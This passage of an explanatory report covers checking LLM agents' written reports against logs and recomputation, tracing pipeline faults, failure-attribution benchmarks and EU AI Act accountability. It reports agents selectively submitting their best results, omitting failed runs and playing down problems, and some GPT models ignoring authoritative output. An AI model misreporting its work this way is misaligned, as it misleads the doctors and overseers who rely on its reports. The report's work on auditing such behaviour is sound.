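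The researchers also gave an LLM, Claude Opus 5.5, the text around each number and the three best-matching entries, and asked it to decide.

| Method | Supported numbers accepted | Unsupported numbers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the value anywhere | 158 of 158 | 50 of 53 |
| Checker that compares words | 78 of 158 | 7 of 53 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 150 of 158 | 19 of 53 |

The checker missed half of the supported numbers in this sample, but the researchers had deliberately included many numbers that it had certified. In a typical paper, it would miss about two-thirds. Most of the numbers it didn't certify were fine, so a missing certificate is a reason to check a number, not evidence that it is wrong.

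The two methods work well together. Both accepted 52 of the numbers not used to tune any method, and 51 of those were supported. A hospital could automatically accept numbers that both methods accept and have a person check the rest. The checker needs no LLM, so rerunning it costs almost nothing, but it ran out of time on 15 of the benchmark's 135 papers because their result files were so large.

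### An LLM that reads the log

A checker given three entries can judge a number but not a whole report. An LLM can check the whole report by reading it alongside the execution log. In *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) used this method on agents built on eight LLMs, which worked on research and business projects for a simulated user. They gave Gemini 3 Flash each reply and the agent's record of its work, and it listed factual errors, important results the reply left out, and problems the reply played down. At 256 points in the projects, it found an average of 0.73 errors and 0.68 omissions per reply.

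This approach can catch more kinds of error than any other here. An LLM can detect that "unlikely" doesn't fit 0.401, or that the log has "diabetes: 0" for a patient whose record shows diabetes, provided the log also includes the record. It takes one call per reply, but the input can be long because the record could run to 120,000 characters.

The counts are rough, however. Jiang and colleagues compared another part of their system with human judgments, but not this checker. They also kept only the end of a long record, so the checker could miss a failed analysis that an agent ran early on, or mark a true statement about early work as an error because the supporting lines were missing.

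Other studies suggest that LLM checkers are too generous. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) used Claude Haiku 4.5 to compare coding agents' claims about their work with the logs. In a sample of 99 claims that simple matching rules couldn't settle, a human reader judged 63 unsupported, and Haiku accepted 37 of those. They therefore drew no conclusions from Haiku's verdicts. Haiku is a small model and these were difficult claims, so a stronger LLM would probably do better on ordinary reports.

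The result of a check also depends on which LLM does it. In the benchmark that Alfaqeeh and colleagues studied, GPT-6 Astra inspected each paper and its files for signs of misreporting. It passed 6 of a sample of 30 papers, while Claude Opus 5.5, given the same instructions, passed 12. Each LLM nearly always gave the same verdict when it judged a paper again, so repeating the check with one LLM would not have revealed the disagreement.

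An LLM checker may also examine only the main numbers. GPT-6 Astra rated the agent that used Claude Opus 5.5 highly for integrity, but the word-comparing checker could certify only 14% of that agent's numbers, compared with 63% for another agent with a similar rating. The rating was based partly on two or three traceability questions per paper. The researchers hypothesize that the agent reported its main results carefully and the rest carelessly.

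### Entailment scores

A method that needs less computing power uses a small language model trained to judge whether one text entails another, meaning that the second must be true if the first is. The model takes the source and one sentence from the summary, and returns the probability that the source entails the sentence. The summary's entailment score is the average of these probabilities over all its sentences. The model can run on an ordinary computer, even to score thousands of summaries.

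*Faithful by Design* (Williams, 2026) scored 1,800 clinical-trial summaries this way. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each summarised 200 trials for doctors, patients and insurers. One person also rated 51 of the summaries on six qualities, from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). The lowest average by far was 1.55, for unsupported claims. Statistical claims averaged 2.73.

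The entailment score was a poor substitute for these ratings. Its correlation was 0.30 with the overall human rating and −0.06, effectively zero, with the rating for unsupported claims, so it couldn't detect the most common fault. With one rater and 51 summaries, the true correlations could be somewhat higher or lower, but a hospital still couldn't use this score to decide which reports a doctor may see.

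Scores that count supported facts have a similar weakness. FActScore, for example, splits a text into small facts and has an LLM judge whether the source supports each one. Fan and colleagues found a report that reversed the result of a drug study but still scored a perfect 1.00 because it reused the right numbers. Another report correctly described an increase from 2.77 to 5.76 but scored 0.00, apparently because the source text didn't state the direction in similar words.

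### Computing the number again

Checks that compare a report only with saved results would not catch the misread diabetes entry. To find it, someone has to go back to the patient's record and compute the risk with separate code. That gives 0.401, which does not match the reported 23%. Recomputing takes a fraction of a second for a fixed formula, but for a survival analysis of thousands of patients it means repeating most of the work.

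Sometimes the report contains enough information for a partial check. In the heart-failure explanation, adding up the four costs would have shown that they didn't match the total. Psychologists have used such checks on human work for years. A program called statcheck recalculates p-values from the other statistics in a paper. Alfaqeeh and colleagues note that when researchers ran it on roughly a quarter of a million p-values, about half of the papers contained at least one that didn't match the recalculated value.

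Another check, the GRIM test, looks for impossible averages. Suppose a report states that 12 patients had an average of 1.45 earlier admissions. The total number of admissions must be whole, but 17 would give an average of 1.42 and 18 would give 1.50, so 1.45 can't be right. These tests don't require access to the data, but a report can pass them all even if it describes the wrong patients.

A second program helps only if it doesn't repeat the first one's mistake, and the Moorfields agent made the same mistake in repeated runs. A script gives better evidence if a person or a different LLM writes it without seeing the first one than if the same agent writes it again.

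Disagreement is also hard to interpret when the analysis involves choices, because two reasonable analyses can give different estimates. Recomputation is therefore most useful for figures with one right answer, such as the number of eligible patients or the output of a fixed formula.

### True numbers that leave something out

A summary can mislead even if every number in it is correct. "The risk of readmission is 40%" would pass every check above but leaves out that the interval runs from 15% to 70%. It might also leave out that the first analysis crashed, or that another reasonable analysis gave 28%.

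In an analysis of brain scans, Fan and colleagues first found 10,041 connections between brain regions that differed between obese people and people of normal weight. After they adjusted for body mass index, only 8 remained. A report that gave only the first number would be accurate, but readers would think that being in the obese group mattered apart from body mass index. The claim-locked method prevents this by storing both counts as one statement, so neither can appear alone.

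Readers can't rely on a report's list of limitations to reveal serious errors. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a report by GLM-5.2 that ranked the barriers to technology adoption in small companies. The report listed five limitations but did not mention that the ranking followed directly from weights the agent had set by hand, or that the task called for the accuracy of a prediction instead of a ranking.

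Agents also choose which results to report. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a study by the research institute Epoch AI in which agents trained many nearly identical models, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned the selection only briefly or not at all. In the readmission example, an agent that ran five analyses could report only the 0.41, and that number would still match the log.

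Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured omission in coding agents as

omission = 1 − (logged actions that the report mentions ÷ all logged actions)

In a study of more than 5,000 real sessions, agents took about 65 actions per session on average and made about four claims in their final reports. The omission rate was about 91%. An LLM that tried to reconstruct the log from the report alone recovered roughly a fifth of it.

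A report that omits many of an agent's actions isn't necessarily faulty, because readers don't want to hear about every file the agent opened. Reports from sessions that later needed human correction omitted about the same share of actions as other reports, so that share can't be used to identify a bad report. A useful check has to look for specific information that the report should include.

The hospital could write that list in advance. The list might require every risk report to give the interval, the number of analyses run, any failed diagnostic and the range of results. Code can compare the list with the report. PCN makes this easier, because the tags used to verify numbers also show which stored claims the report never uses. If the software stored the interval's two limits as claims and no tag refers to them, the interval is missing. A fixed list can't cover problems that nobody expected,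 such as GLM-5.2's change of question.

An LLM that reads the log can also look for those, with the weaknesses already described. It may be better to ask the agent for this information before it writes. Jiang and colleagues added a message telling agents to answer the question first, then state what they did, the result, the next step and where to find the evidence, and to define any unfamiliar names. Omissions fell from 0.68 to 0.54 per reply, and errors from 0.73 to 0.53. Just reminding agents that the user hadn't seen their work barely helped. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) found that reports aimed at specific information filled more gaps than ordinary summaries with the same limit on generated text.

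Entailment scores can't detect one-sided reporting, because they cover only the sentences in the summary. A related score, for contradictions, was positively correlated with human ratings of how balanced the reporting was (95% interval 0.22 to 0.66). Williams suggests that the score is therefore sensitive to one-sided reporting, but the correlation means that summaries with more apparent contradictions tended to be more balanced. A hospital that used a high score to flag one-sided reports would tend to flag the wrong ones.

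A log doesn't contain contrary results that the agent never computed, so finding them requires running other reasonable analyses. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) used AI agents to run many defensible versions of the analyses in published studies, which shows whether each published estimate is typical or depends on a narrow set of choices. In five papers, the original authors had stated that a result was robust, but the data did not support the claim. The researchers stress that this doesn't prove selective reporting, because there are innocent reasons for choosing one analysis over another. They recommend letting the original authors respond before anyone publishes such findings.

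| Check | Failed run | Wide interval | Contrary result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCN or SymGen alone | No | No | No |
| Code with a list of required items | If the log records it | If the pipeline computed it | If the agent computed and saved it |
| LLM that reads the log | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes, if the log contains it |
| Entailment score | No | No | No |
| Many new analyses | No | Partly, by showing how much the estimates vary | Yes, even if the agent never computed it |

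The second and third methods depend on a complete log. An agent that chooses which results to save can leave a failed run out of both the log and the summary. In the coding sessions, the surrounding software recorded every action automatically, and a hospital's pipeline should do the same.

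## How is the stage that caused a wrong answer found?

If a doctor doubts the sentence "readmission is unlikely", the hospital can work backward from it to the stage that went wrong, either by reading what the software saved or by rerunning part of the pipeline with one thing changed. Both methods depend on what the hospital stored during the original run.

### What to store

| Item | What can happen without it |
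|---|---|
| Version of the data | Someone later corrects the file, and the "Y" that the code misread is gone |
| Code | The agent writes a new program next time, and nobody can find the line that looked for "yes" |
| Package versions | An updated library treats missing values differently and returns other coefficients |
| Random seeds | A random forest fitted again gives a slightly different risk |
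| LLM version and settings | The provider replaces the LLM, and the same prompt produces different code |
| Prompts | Nobody can tell whether the request mentioned the 30-day window |
| Tool results | A wrong number in the report could be a miscalculation or a misquotation |
| Every draft of the summary | Nobody can tell which rewrite turned "about as likely as not" into "unlikely" |

Even this list can be too short for an exact replay. A seed fixes the sequence of random numbers a program draws, but not the program's current position in it. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) tested how this affects a replay. They saved 24 states from the middle of runs in which tools failed at random, restored each state, and compared what followed with the original run. A fixed set of rules chose the actions, so no LLM added randomness.

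Copies restored from the same state always agreed with one another. But they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of the 24 when tools failed 20% of the time, because the restored programs had restarted the random sequence from the wrong place. When the researchers also saved the position in the sequence, all 24 matched. The task's final grade was the same in every case, so comparing only the final results would have missed the problem. A hospital that tests its replay system should therefore compare a replay with the original run, not just with another replay.

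An LLM that runs on a company's servers may never reproduce a run exactly, no matter what the hospital stores. In that case, Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend continuing the run several times with the change and several times without it, then comparing the two sets of results.

### From a claim back to its source

PROV is a standard format for provenance from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) summarises PROV as describing everything with three kinds of item. An entity is a piece of data, an activity is a process, and an agent is the person or software responsible for the activity. Named links connect these items. For example, an activity "used" one entity, and another entity "wasGeneratedBy" that activity.

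PROV predates LLM agents and has no specific way to represent a prompt. Souza and colleagues extend it to treat each tool run and LLM call as an activity and each prompt and reply as an entity, and to record the LLM's name, provider and temperature. An LLM's reply is therefore in the same graph as the patient data and the statistical model's output, so one search can cover all three.

Suppose the code misread the diabetes entry of the 70-year-old patient. A backward search from the summary would go like this:

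1. An LLM call generated the sentence "readmission is unlikely".
2. The call used a prompt that contained the risk 0.231.
3. A run of the readmission model generated 0.231.
4. That run used two inputs, age 70 and diabetes 0.
5. A conversion script generated the 0.
6. The script used the patient's record, which has "diabetes: yes".

The record and the script's output disagree, so the fault is in the script. If the LLM had chosen the wrong word instead, the same search would find a diabetes value of 1 and a risk of 0.401, and the first disagreement would be between the prompt and the sentence. A forward search of the graph from the faulty script can also list every other patient whose summary depends on it.

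The graph only records what each step received and returned, so a person or another program still has to notice the disagreement. The graph also needs enough detail to show where it arose. The software that Souza and colleagues built saves the inputs and outputs of each function a programmer has marked. If one marked function loads the record, converts it and runs the model, the graph shows "diabetes: yes" and 0.231 but not the values in between.

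The researchers demonstrated the system on a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. A physics model scores the options for each new layer, and GPT-4o chooses one. Each choice influences the next decision, so a single mistake can affect many layers. The test was preliminary, and the live link between the printer's sensors and the simulation was unfinished. The software saved only an ID and a name for each agent, although the format can also record the versions of the agent's tools.

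### What a log in time order leaves out

A hospital has to set up PROV-AGENT before the run it wants to examine. Otherwise, it will probably have an ordinary log that lists the agent's actions in order, which can be misleading. For example, an agent might load *patients.csv*, correct the diabetes column, save the result as *patients_clean.csv*, and then fit the model to *patients.csv*. The log would list loading, cleaning and fitting, which looks fine even though the agent didn't fit the model to the cleaned file.

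AgentTrails, a prototype from New York University, tries to recover such links afterward. Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTTRAILS*, describe how it turns a log into a graph:

1. It collects the names of everything each tool call produced, such as file names, ID numbers and web addresses.
2. It draws a link wherever a later call mentions one of those names.
3. It lists weaker candidates, such as a column name or value that appears in both an earlier result and a later request.
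4. An LLM suggests changes to the graph, and the software accepts only those that refer to real items and run forward in time.

The graph marks which links came from exact names and which came from guesses. For the hospital's agent, it would show *patients_clean.csv* with no link to the model.

In one example, an agent calculates a frequency for a hypothetical hydrogen atom. It first computes a quantity, A, from physical constants and several other values. It then uses A to calculate two energies, and uses both energies to calculate the frequency. These calls can be far apart in the log, so a reader might think the two energies independently confirm each other. The graph shows that both depend on A, so an error in A would make both wrong.

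AgentTrails can also overlay several runs. In a comparison of three runs of a gene analysis, the highest-scoring run went fairly directly from data to result, while the others made extra calls off that path. Those calls are reasonable places to look for a fault, though they aren't necessarily wrong.

The accuracy of the recovered links is still unclear. Wu and colleagues marked 234 true links in ten logs by hand and call the early results promising, but they have not finished the evaluation. Files with distinctive names should be easy to trace, but a bare 0 for diabetes would be much harder because a log may contain hundreds of zeros.

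### Rerunning 11,007 simulator calls

A dependency graph shows which results an agent used, but not whether the right result was available to it. To find that out, *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (Zhang, Chundur and colleagues, 2026) reran every calculation its agents had made.

The agents used PHREEQC, a program that simulates the chemistry of water and minerals. It is deterministic, so the same input always gives the same output. The test had 158 multiple-choice questions, each about one simulation result, such as the acidity (pH) after a reaction. The researchers started with 200 questions and removed 42 defective ones. On most of the numerical questions, the wrong options differed from the right one only in the last digit.

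PHREEQC writes its results to a report of up to about 847,000 characters. In one arrangement, the software pasted the report into the conversation, shortened to 100,000 characters if necessary. In another, the software supplied a table of contents, and the agent chose which lines to open. The agent could also have PHREEQC write selected results to a second file, which gives the same values with more digits.

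With the table of contents, accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points for GPT-5.1 and 7.9 for GPT-5.2, though the second drop could be chance. It barely changed for GPT-5.4 and two Claude models. To find the stage where correct answers were lost, Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the input files from 5,773 runs and repeated all 11,007 simulator calls. Of the 5,009 repeated reports they compared with the stored originals, 4,971 were identical and the rest differed only in the order of their lines.

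They then asked three questions about each run on the 137 numerical items:

1. Did any of the agent's simulations print the right value?
2. If so, did the value appear in anything the agent read?
3. If the agent saw the value, did it give that answer?

A program answered all three by searching for the number, with no LLM or person as judge. When the researchers read 58 runs themselves, they agreed with the program on 52. Multiplying the three rates gives the share of runs in which the agent computed the right value, saw it and used it. The results for GPT-5.2 were:

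| How the agent got the report | Computed | Seen, if computed | Used, if seen | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted into the conversation | 65.0% | 96.6% | 95.3% | 60% |
| Table of contents | 62.5% | 90.7% | 82.4% | 47% |
| Table of contents, with an instruction to round correctly | 66.4% | 89.0% | 81.5% | 48% |
| Table of contents, with an instruction to answer from the report | 63.1% | 95.4% | 98.8% | 59% |

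The agent computed the right value about equally often in all four arrangements, so better chemistry calculations would not have helped. Most of the loss came at the last step.

This happened because the agents often skipped the report. With a table of contents, the three GPT models read none of the report in 42% to 60% of runs, and mostly answered from the second file, which they had designed themselves. In one run, the report gave a pH of 2.751, which was the right option. GPT-5.1 read only its own file, which had 2.75065, and chose 2.750 because it cut off the extra digits instead of rounding.

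When rounding led to the right option and cutting off digits led to a wrong one, GPT-5.2 chose that wrong option in 26 of 35 runs and GPT-5.1 in 19 of 27. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 1 of 35. It skipped the report in only about a tenth of its runs.

Telling the GPT models how to round hardly changed anything, and they still chose the wrong option in about seven of ten such cases, which suggests that the problem wasn't an inability to round. Accuracy improved when an instruction named the report as the authoritative source and told the models not to answer from their own files. They then skipped the report in less than 2% of runs, and when they saw the right value, they used it about 99% of the time. GPT-5.2 regained all the accuracy it had lost, and GPT-5.1 regained more than half. Pasting in every report that fitted within 100,000 characters worked about as well and needed no instruction.

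The agents had not all run the same simulations, which might have affected the comparison. Zhang and colleagues therefore stopped 131 GPT-5.2 runs after the first successful simulation and continued each one three times with the pasted report and three times with the table of contents. With the simulation fixed, the agent was right 71.2% of the time with the pasted report and 61.8% with the table of contents. This is good evidence that the way the agent received the report caused the loss in accuracy.

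GPT-5.4 also skipped the report in 42% of its runs, but final accuracy would not have revealed this. The model computed the right value more often with the table of contents, and the two effects cancelled out. When told to use the report, it scored about eight points higher than in either original arrangement.

GPT-5.1 would still have lost 8.5 points if every answer with missing digits had counted as correct, so cutting off digits doesn't explain all of the loss. Sometimes the agent's own file contained a different quantity, and the agent reported that instead. The GPT models also ran at their default settings, and newer models may check their sources more carefully. Still, a pipeline that saves results in several files should include an instruction telling the LLM which one to quote, since adding it takes almost no effort.

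The three questions also distinguish the two readmission errors. The misread diabetes entry fails the first question because the pipeline never computes 0.40. The unsuitable word fails only the third.

An audit like this is harder for a model that the agent fits itself. A random forest depends on random samples of the data, and sometimes on the order of the rows and the version of the library. If a rerun returns 0.41 instead of 0.40, the difference could be due to a fault or to chance. Zhang and colleagues also had an answer key, which a hospital lacks. The hospital could still check whether the LLM received and used the number that the model returned, but it would have to recompute that number independently to check whether it was right.

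### The decisive error

When a run has dozens of steps and nobody has time to rerun them, researchers often give the log to an LLM and ask which step caused the failure. The step they usually want is the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the outcome right:

decisive error = min { i : correcting step i makes the run succeed }

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which several agents had to count the films that two rankings had in common. At step 12, one agent retrieved a table with the film *Demon Slayer* in tenth place. At step 16, another agent left that film out of the top ten and included the one just below it. At step 19, the system answered five, when the right answer was six. The decisive error is at step 16, where the mistake began, even though correcting step 19 would also have fixed the answer.

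The usual test of such methods is Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs by groups of LLM agents. Experts marked the decisive step in each run. In 126 runs, an algorithm assembled the agents, and these runs average about 9 steps. The other 58 come from a hand-built system and average about 52 steps.

The benchmark came with three simple methods, in which an LLM reads the whole log at once, goes through it step by step, or repeatedly decides which half contains the error. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports that these methods found the step containing the error in 16% to 18% of the shorter runs, compared with 19% for random guessing. In the longer runs, they found it in 5% to 7%.

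Newer methods first work out how information passed between the steps. EMFA, a method by Liao and colleagues, works backward from the final answer through the steps that contributed to it and marks where an error entered, spread or was corrected. It also looks for loops in which the agents repeat the same attempt without progress. It then narrows the search to at most four candidate errors and asks an LLM whether correcting each one would have made the run succeed.

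*DCFA* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) builds a similar graph and picks a first likely source of the error. It then examines that source's neighbours in the graph and estimates how much closer each correction would bring the run to the right answer. DeFA splits a long log into segments and gives the LLM each one in full with summaries of the others, so that the LLM can follow an error across segments.

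| Method | LLM | Shorter runs | Longer runs | All 184 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | | 19% | 4% | 14% |
| Whole log at once | GLM-5.2 | | | 18% |
| DCFA | DeepSeek-R1-671B | 53% | 22% | 43% |
| EMFA | GPT-4o | 50% | 33% | 45% |
| DeFA | GLM-5.2 | | | 53% |

The LLMs differ, so small gaps between the methods mean little. DCFA also had an advantage because it uses the correct answer to the task. EMFA does not use the correct answer, which a hospital usually would not have.

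The best of these methods still identifies the wrong step in nearly half of the runs. DeFA came within three steps of the right one in 72% of runs, but giving GLM-5.2 the whole log did so in 69%. A hospital that only wants to know roughly where an error occurred may not need DeFA.

### High scores and easy clues

Scores are much higher on a newer benchmark, *Who&When Pro* (2026). It contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying a successful run exactly up to some point and inserting an error there, so the faulty step is known. On 300 of these runs, DeFA with GLM-5.2 found the faulty step 80% of the time, compared with 70% for GLM-5.2 reading the whole log at once.

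Some inserted errors are easy to recognise without understanding the run. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple classifier that reads the reasoning in each step separately, without the other steps. It picked the faulty step in 95% of runs from one of the benchmark's agent systems and 100% from another. GPT-4.1, which read the whole log, was right in 59% of runs from the second system. In that system, the agent's written reasoning also stopped right after the inserted error in 310 of 311 runs, so choosing the last step with reasoning would almost always be correct.

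The LLMs that Xu and Gao trained on these runs learned that trick. They scored nearly 100%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when the researchers added ordinary reasoning after the error. The scores of LLMs without this training fell by at most 9 points. DeFA uses LLMs without this training, so it probably doesn't depend much on the trick. But its 80% is weak evidence of how well it finds errors that agents make by themselves. On another benchmark, a classifier that read one turn at a time found 66% of the inserted errors and only 20% of the natural ones.

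A more basic objection to EMFA, DCFA and DeFA is that all three ask an LLM to imagine what would have happened after a correction, without making the correction and running the agent again. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that a reader of a finished log can't tell what caused a failure from what merely happened in the same run. They say that testing a cause requires restoring the run, changing one thing and letting it continue. The experts who labelled Who&When also relied on judgment, so its scores measure agreement with those experts. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that a failure often has several plausible explanations, so a benchmark that accepts only one marks the others wrong.

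An LLM that can run code may do better than one that only reads. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, GPT-5.2 Codex investigated failed programming tasks by running the code and its tests. Its conclusions agreed with human ones almost as well as the humans agreed with each other (kappa of 0.83, compared with 0.93). Some LLMs gained less from running code, and weaker ones too often attributed the agent's mistakes to the task.

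### When two faults are each enough

The definition of a decisive error assumes that correcting one step can fix the outcome. Suppose the code misreads the diabetes entry, and the LLM also has a habit of calling a risk of 0.40 "unlikely". The hospital tests each fault by correcting it alone:

| Diabetes entry | LLM's choice of words | Risk | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread | Faulty | 0.23 | "readmission is unlikely" |
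| Corrected | Faulty | 0.40 | "readmission is unlikely" |
| Misread | Corrected | 0.23 | "readmission is unlikely" |
| Corrected | Corrected | 0.40 | "readmission is about as likely as not" |

The code fault and the wording fault are each enough to produce the wrong sentence, so correcting only one leaves the sentence unchanged. A test that tries one correction at a time would not identify either as the cause, and by the definition this run has no decisive error.

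In *CausalLoss-Fin*, Sharma (2026) tested this kind of case with simulated payments. Messages between financial systems arrived late or not at all, which caused a program that handled problem payments to lose money. Sharma planted known faults in 545 cases. In 70 of them, either of two faults was enough to cause the loss. Repairing one message at a time never identified the cause in these 70 cases, but searching for the smallest group of messages whose repair removed the loss always did. The search took only 2.3 reruns per case on average.

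The problem was uncommon in simulated cases without planted faults. Among those where faulty messages affected the loss, no single repair made a difference in 5.6% (95% interval 3.1% to 8.7%), although repairing everything did. The rate in a hospital could be quite different. Sharma's programs also followed fixed rules and contained no LLM, so every rerun was exact.

In the same study, a method that could only change the program's own actions attributed every loss caused by a missing message to the program. A hospital that tests only the LLM's steps will likewise blame the LLM when a late laboratory result caused the error.

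Two faults can also combine in the opposite way, so that correcting either one is enough. Say the hospital phones everyone with a risk above 0.30, and the code records the patient's age as 60 instead of 70. The calculated risk falls from 0.40 to 0.31, and the patient still gets a call. If someone has also typed the model's constant as −4.3 instead of −4.0, the risk falls to 0.25 and nobody calls. Correcting either mistake would bring the risk back above 0.30, and the patient would get the call. The definition identifies only the earlier mistake, although both need fixing.

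Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI*, propose reporting all the smallest sets of corrections that work, which they call the minimal repair family. For the two examples it would be:

- wrong sentence: {code and wording}
- missed call: {age}, {constant}

A score for each fault would hide this difference. Shapley values, which underlie SHAP, would assign half the blame to each fault in both examples, although one example needs two repairs and the other needs only one.

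Li and colleagues' method tries single corrections first and then pairs. It found the complete family in all 90 simulated cases it was designed for, averaging 25 reruns, compared with 56 for trying every single correction and pair. It also succeeded in all 24 cases with a small LLM. An LLM that only read the log found none of the cases that needed two corrections.

The method would miss the readmission example. To save reruns, it tests a pair of steps only if neither influences the other, and in that example the code produces the number that the LLM describes. In 30 test cases with one fault upstream of the other, the method gave no answer. Testing every pair would solve this, and a short pipeline would need few reruns. With eight stages, there are 8 single corrections and 28 pairs, so 36 reruns are enough if each gives a clear result. The method also needs a complete record of how the steps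 are connected. When Li and colleagues hid a tenth of the links, its score fell from 1.00 to 0.55.

When a run has multiple faults and no single correction saves it, Wang and colleagues redefine the decisive error as the step whose correction helps most. DCFA measures this by correcting the steps in order, keeping each correction, and crediting each step with the improvement it adds. In the readmission example, correcting the code adds nothing, and correcting the wording then fixes the sentence, so the wording would get all the credit. A hospital that fixed only the wording would still tell the doctor that readmission is unlikely, because the risk would still be 0.23. Wang and colleagues warn against using the method in place of human judgment about who is responsible.

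*Who&When Pro* can't show how well any method handles such cases. According to *ReCast* (2026), *Who&When Pro* includes only runs in which the inserted error alone turned a success into a failure, so one fault is enough to explain each failure.

The hospital can avoid much of the difficulty by testing each stage against its own input instead of the final sentence. It can find the misread entry by comparing the patient's record with the value that reached the model, and the bad wording by giving the LLM a risk of 0.40 and reading its answer. Each test works even if the other stage is faulty. The tests need a standard for each stage, such as a table of which words go with which probabilities. After fixing one fault, the hospital should keep the fix and run the whole pipeline again, because the second fault may only show once the first is gone.

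## Who is responsible for the error?

Even when we know which stage went wrong, it may be unclear who is responsible. Suppose the code misreads the diabetes entry of the 70-year-old patient, the calculated risk falls below the hospital's threshold for a phone call, and the patient becomes seriously ill at home. The software firm that wrote the code, the hospital that relied on it, and the doctor who signed the report may all be responsible, but in different senses.

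### Four kinds of responsibility

- **Causing the error.** The software firm wrote code that looked for "yes" in a file that used "Y".
- **Having been able to prevent it.** The hospital could have compared a few records with the values that reached the model.
- **Owing an explanation.** The patient can ask the hospital why nobody phoned, whoever caused the error.
- **Owing compensation.** This depends on the country's law and on whether the error led to a kind of loss that the law covers.

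A party can have one of these responsibilities without the others. Under product liability law, for example, a manufacturer may have to pay for a defect even if nobody was careless. An explanation often has to come before compensation, because a patient who doesn't know what happened can't easily sue. The Austrian social affairs ministry's *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025) makes this point about decisions by AI systems.

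Many pipelines involve five parties:

| Party | An error it might cause | How it could prevent errors | Who can expect an explanation from it | When it might owe compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the statistical model | Risks that are too high for this hospital's patients | Test the model on similar patients | Its customers, and sometimes the person it scored | A defect injures someone, or it breaks a contract |
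| LLM provider | Calling a risk of 0.40 "unlikely" | Test new versions and announce changes | Its customers | A defect injures someone, or it breaks a contract |
| Firm that joins the two | Misreading "Y" | Test the code and save the prompts | Its customers | A defect injures someone, or it breaks a contract |
| Organisation that uses the result | Using an adult model for a child | Check reports against the computation | The patient or borrower | Its carelessness, or that of its staff, harms someone |
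| Professional who signs | Approving a report without reading the record | Compare the report with the record | The employer, the professional body and often the patient | Careless work harms someone, though the employer often pays |

A signature shows little about whether the professional could have prevented the error. A doctor who signs 100 reports in an eight-hour day has less than five minutes for each. If the screen shows only the summary, the doctor cannot notice that the model received 0 for diabetes. The hospital chose the workload and the screen, so it is more responsible for that failure than the doctor is.

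### The LAAF review

Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, reviewed 122 studies of accountability for LLMs. They treat accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a patient, a court or a regulator. The actor has to explain its conduct to the forum, which can question the actor, judge it and impose consequences.

Their framework has four layers: the LLM and its origins, the application built on it, human review, and the organisation's governance. Each layer has a responsible party, who should be able to produce certain records. For instance, an LLM provider should have test reports, and a professional should have a record of what they reviewed and changed. This helps establish who is responsible for an error, because an investigator can ask each party for specific documents.

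The framework only partly fits these pipelines. Its list of actors omits the developer of a separate statistical model. Chaturvedi and colleagues also assume that a person reviews each output before anyone acts on it, and they explicitly exclude agents that call tools because such agents may act before anyone can review their work. They acknowledge that nobody has tested the framework in practice.

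Its legal guidance is also unreliable. Chaturvedi and colleagues state that the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems have applied since 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them. They rely on a 2023 circular for a US borrower's right to contest a refusal. The regulator withdrew that circular in 2025, and it concerned the reasons a lender must give, not a right to contest the decision.

### The EU AI Act

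The AI Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it in its work. A bank that builds its own credit system is both. The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, and the National Law Review lists credit assessment among them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) changed the start dates less than a week before most of these duties were due to begin.

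| Duty | Who has it | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Build in automatic logging (Article 12) | Provider | 2 December 2027 for credit assessment; 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices |
| Keep logs, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor it (Article 26) | Deployer | The same dates |
| Give the provider of a high-risk system the information and technical access it needs (Article 25) | Suppliers of models and tools | The same dates |
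| Explain individual decisions (Article 86) | Deployer | 2 August 2026, but perhaps unusable until December 2027 |

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. Banks keep them with the records that financial law already requires. But a patient or borrower may take longer than six months to discover an error. The general logging duty also doesn't specifically mention prompts or tables of reasons, so a company might comply and still lack the record that shows where a false sentence came from.

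Evidence of oversight has to be similarly specific. In *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, tells smaller companies that they need more than an organisational chart. A company should be able to name the reviewer and show what authority that person had, what would trigger an intervention, and what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

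The European Commission's *Article 86* gives a person the right to an explanation from the deployer of a high-risk system, covering the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers credit assessment but not systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices.

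Article 86 was not postponed, so it formally began to apply in August 2026. But the rule that classifies systems as high-risk was postponed, so a borrower who invoked Article 86 today could lose on the argument that no credit system legally counts as high-risk yet. The amended Act also exempts most systems already on the market before the postponed part takes effect, unless their design changes significantly. Enforcement is incomplete too. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that, after the amendment, several countries had still not appointed all the authorities the Act requires.

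### When a score counts as a decision

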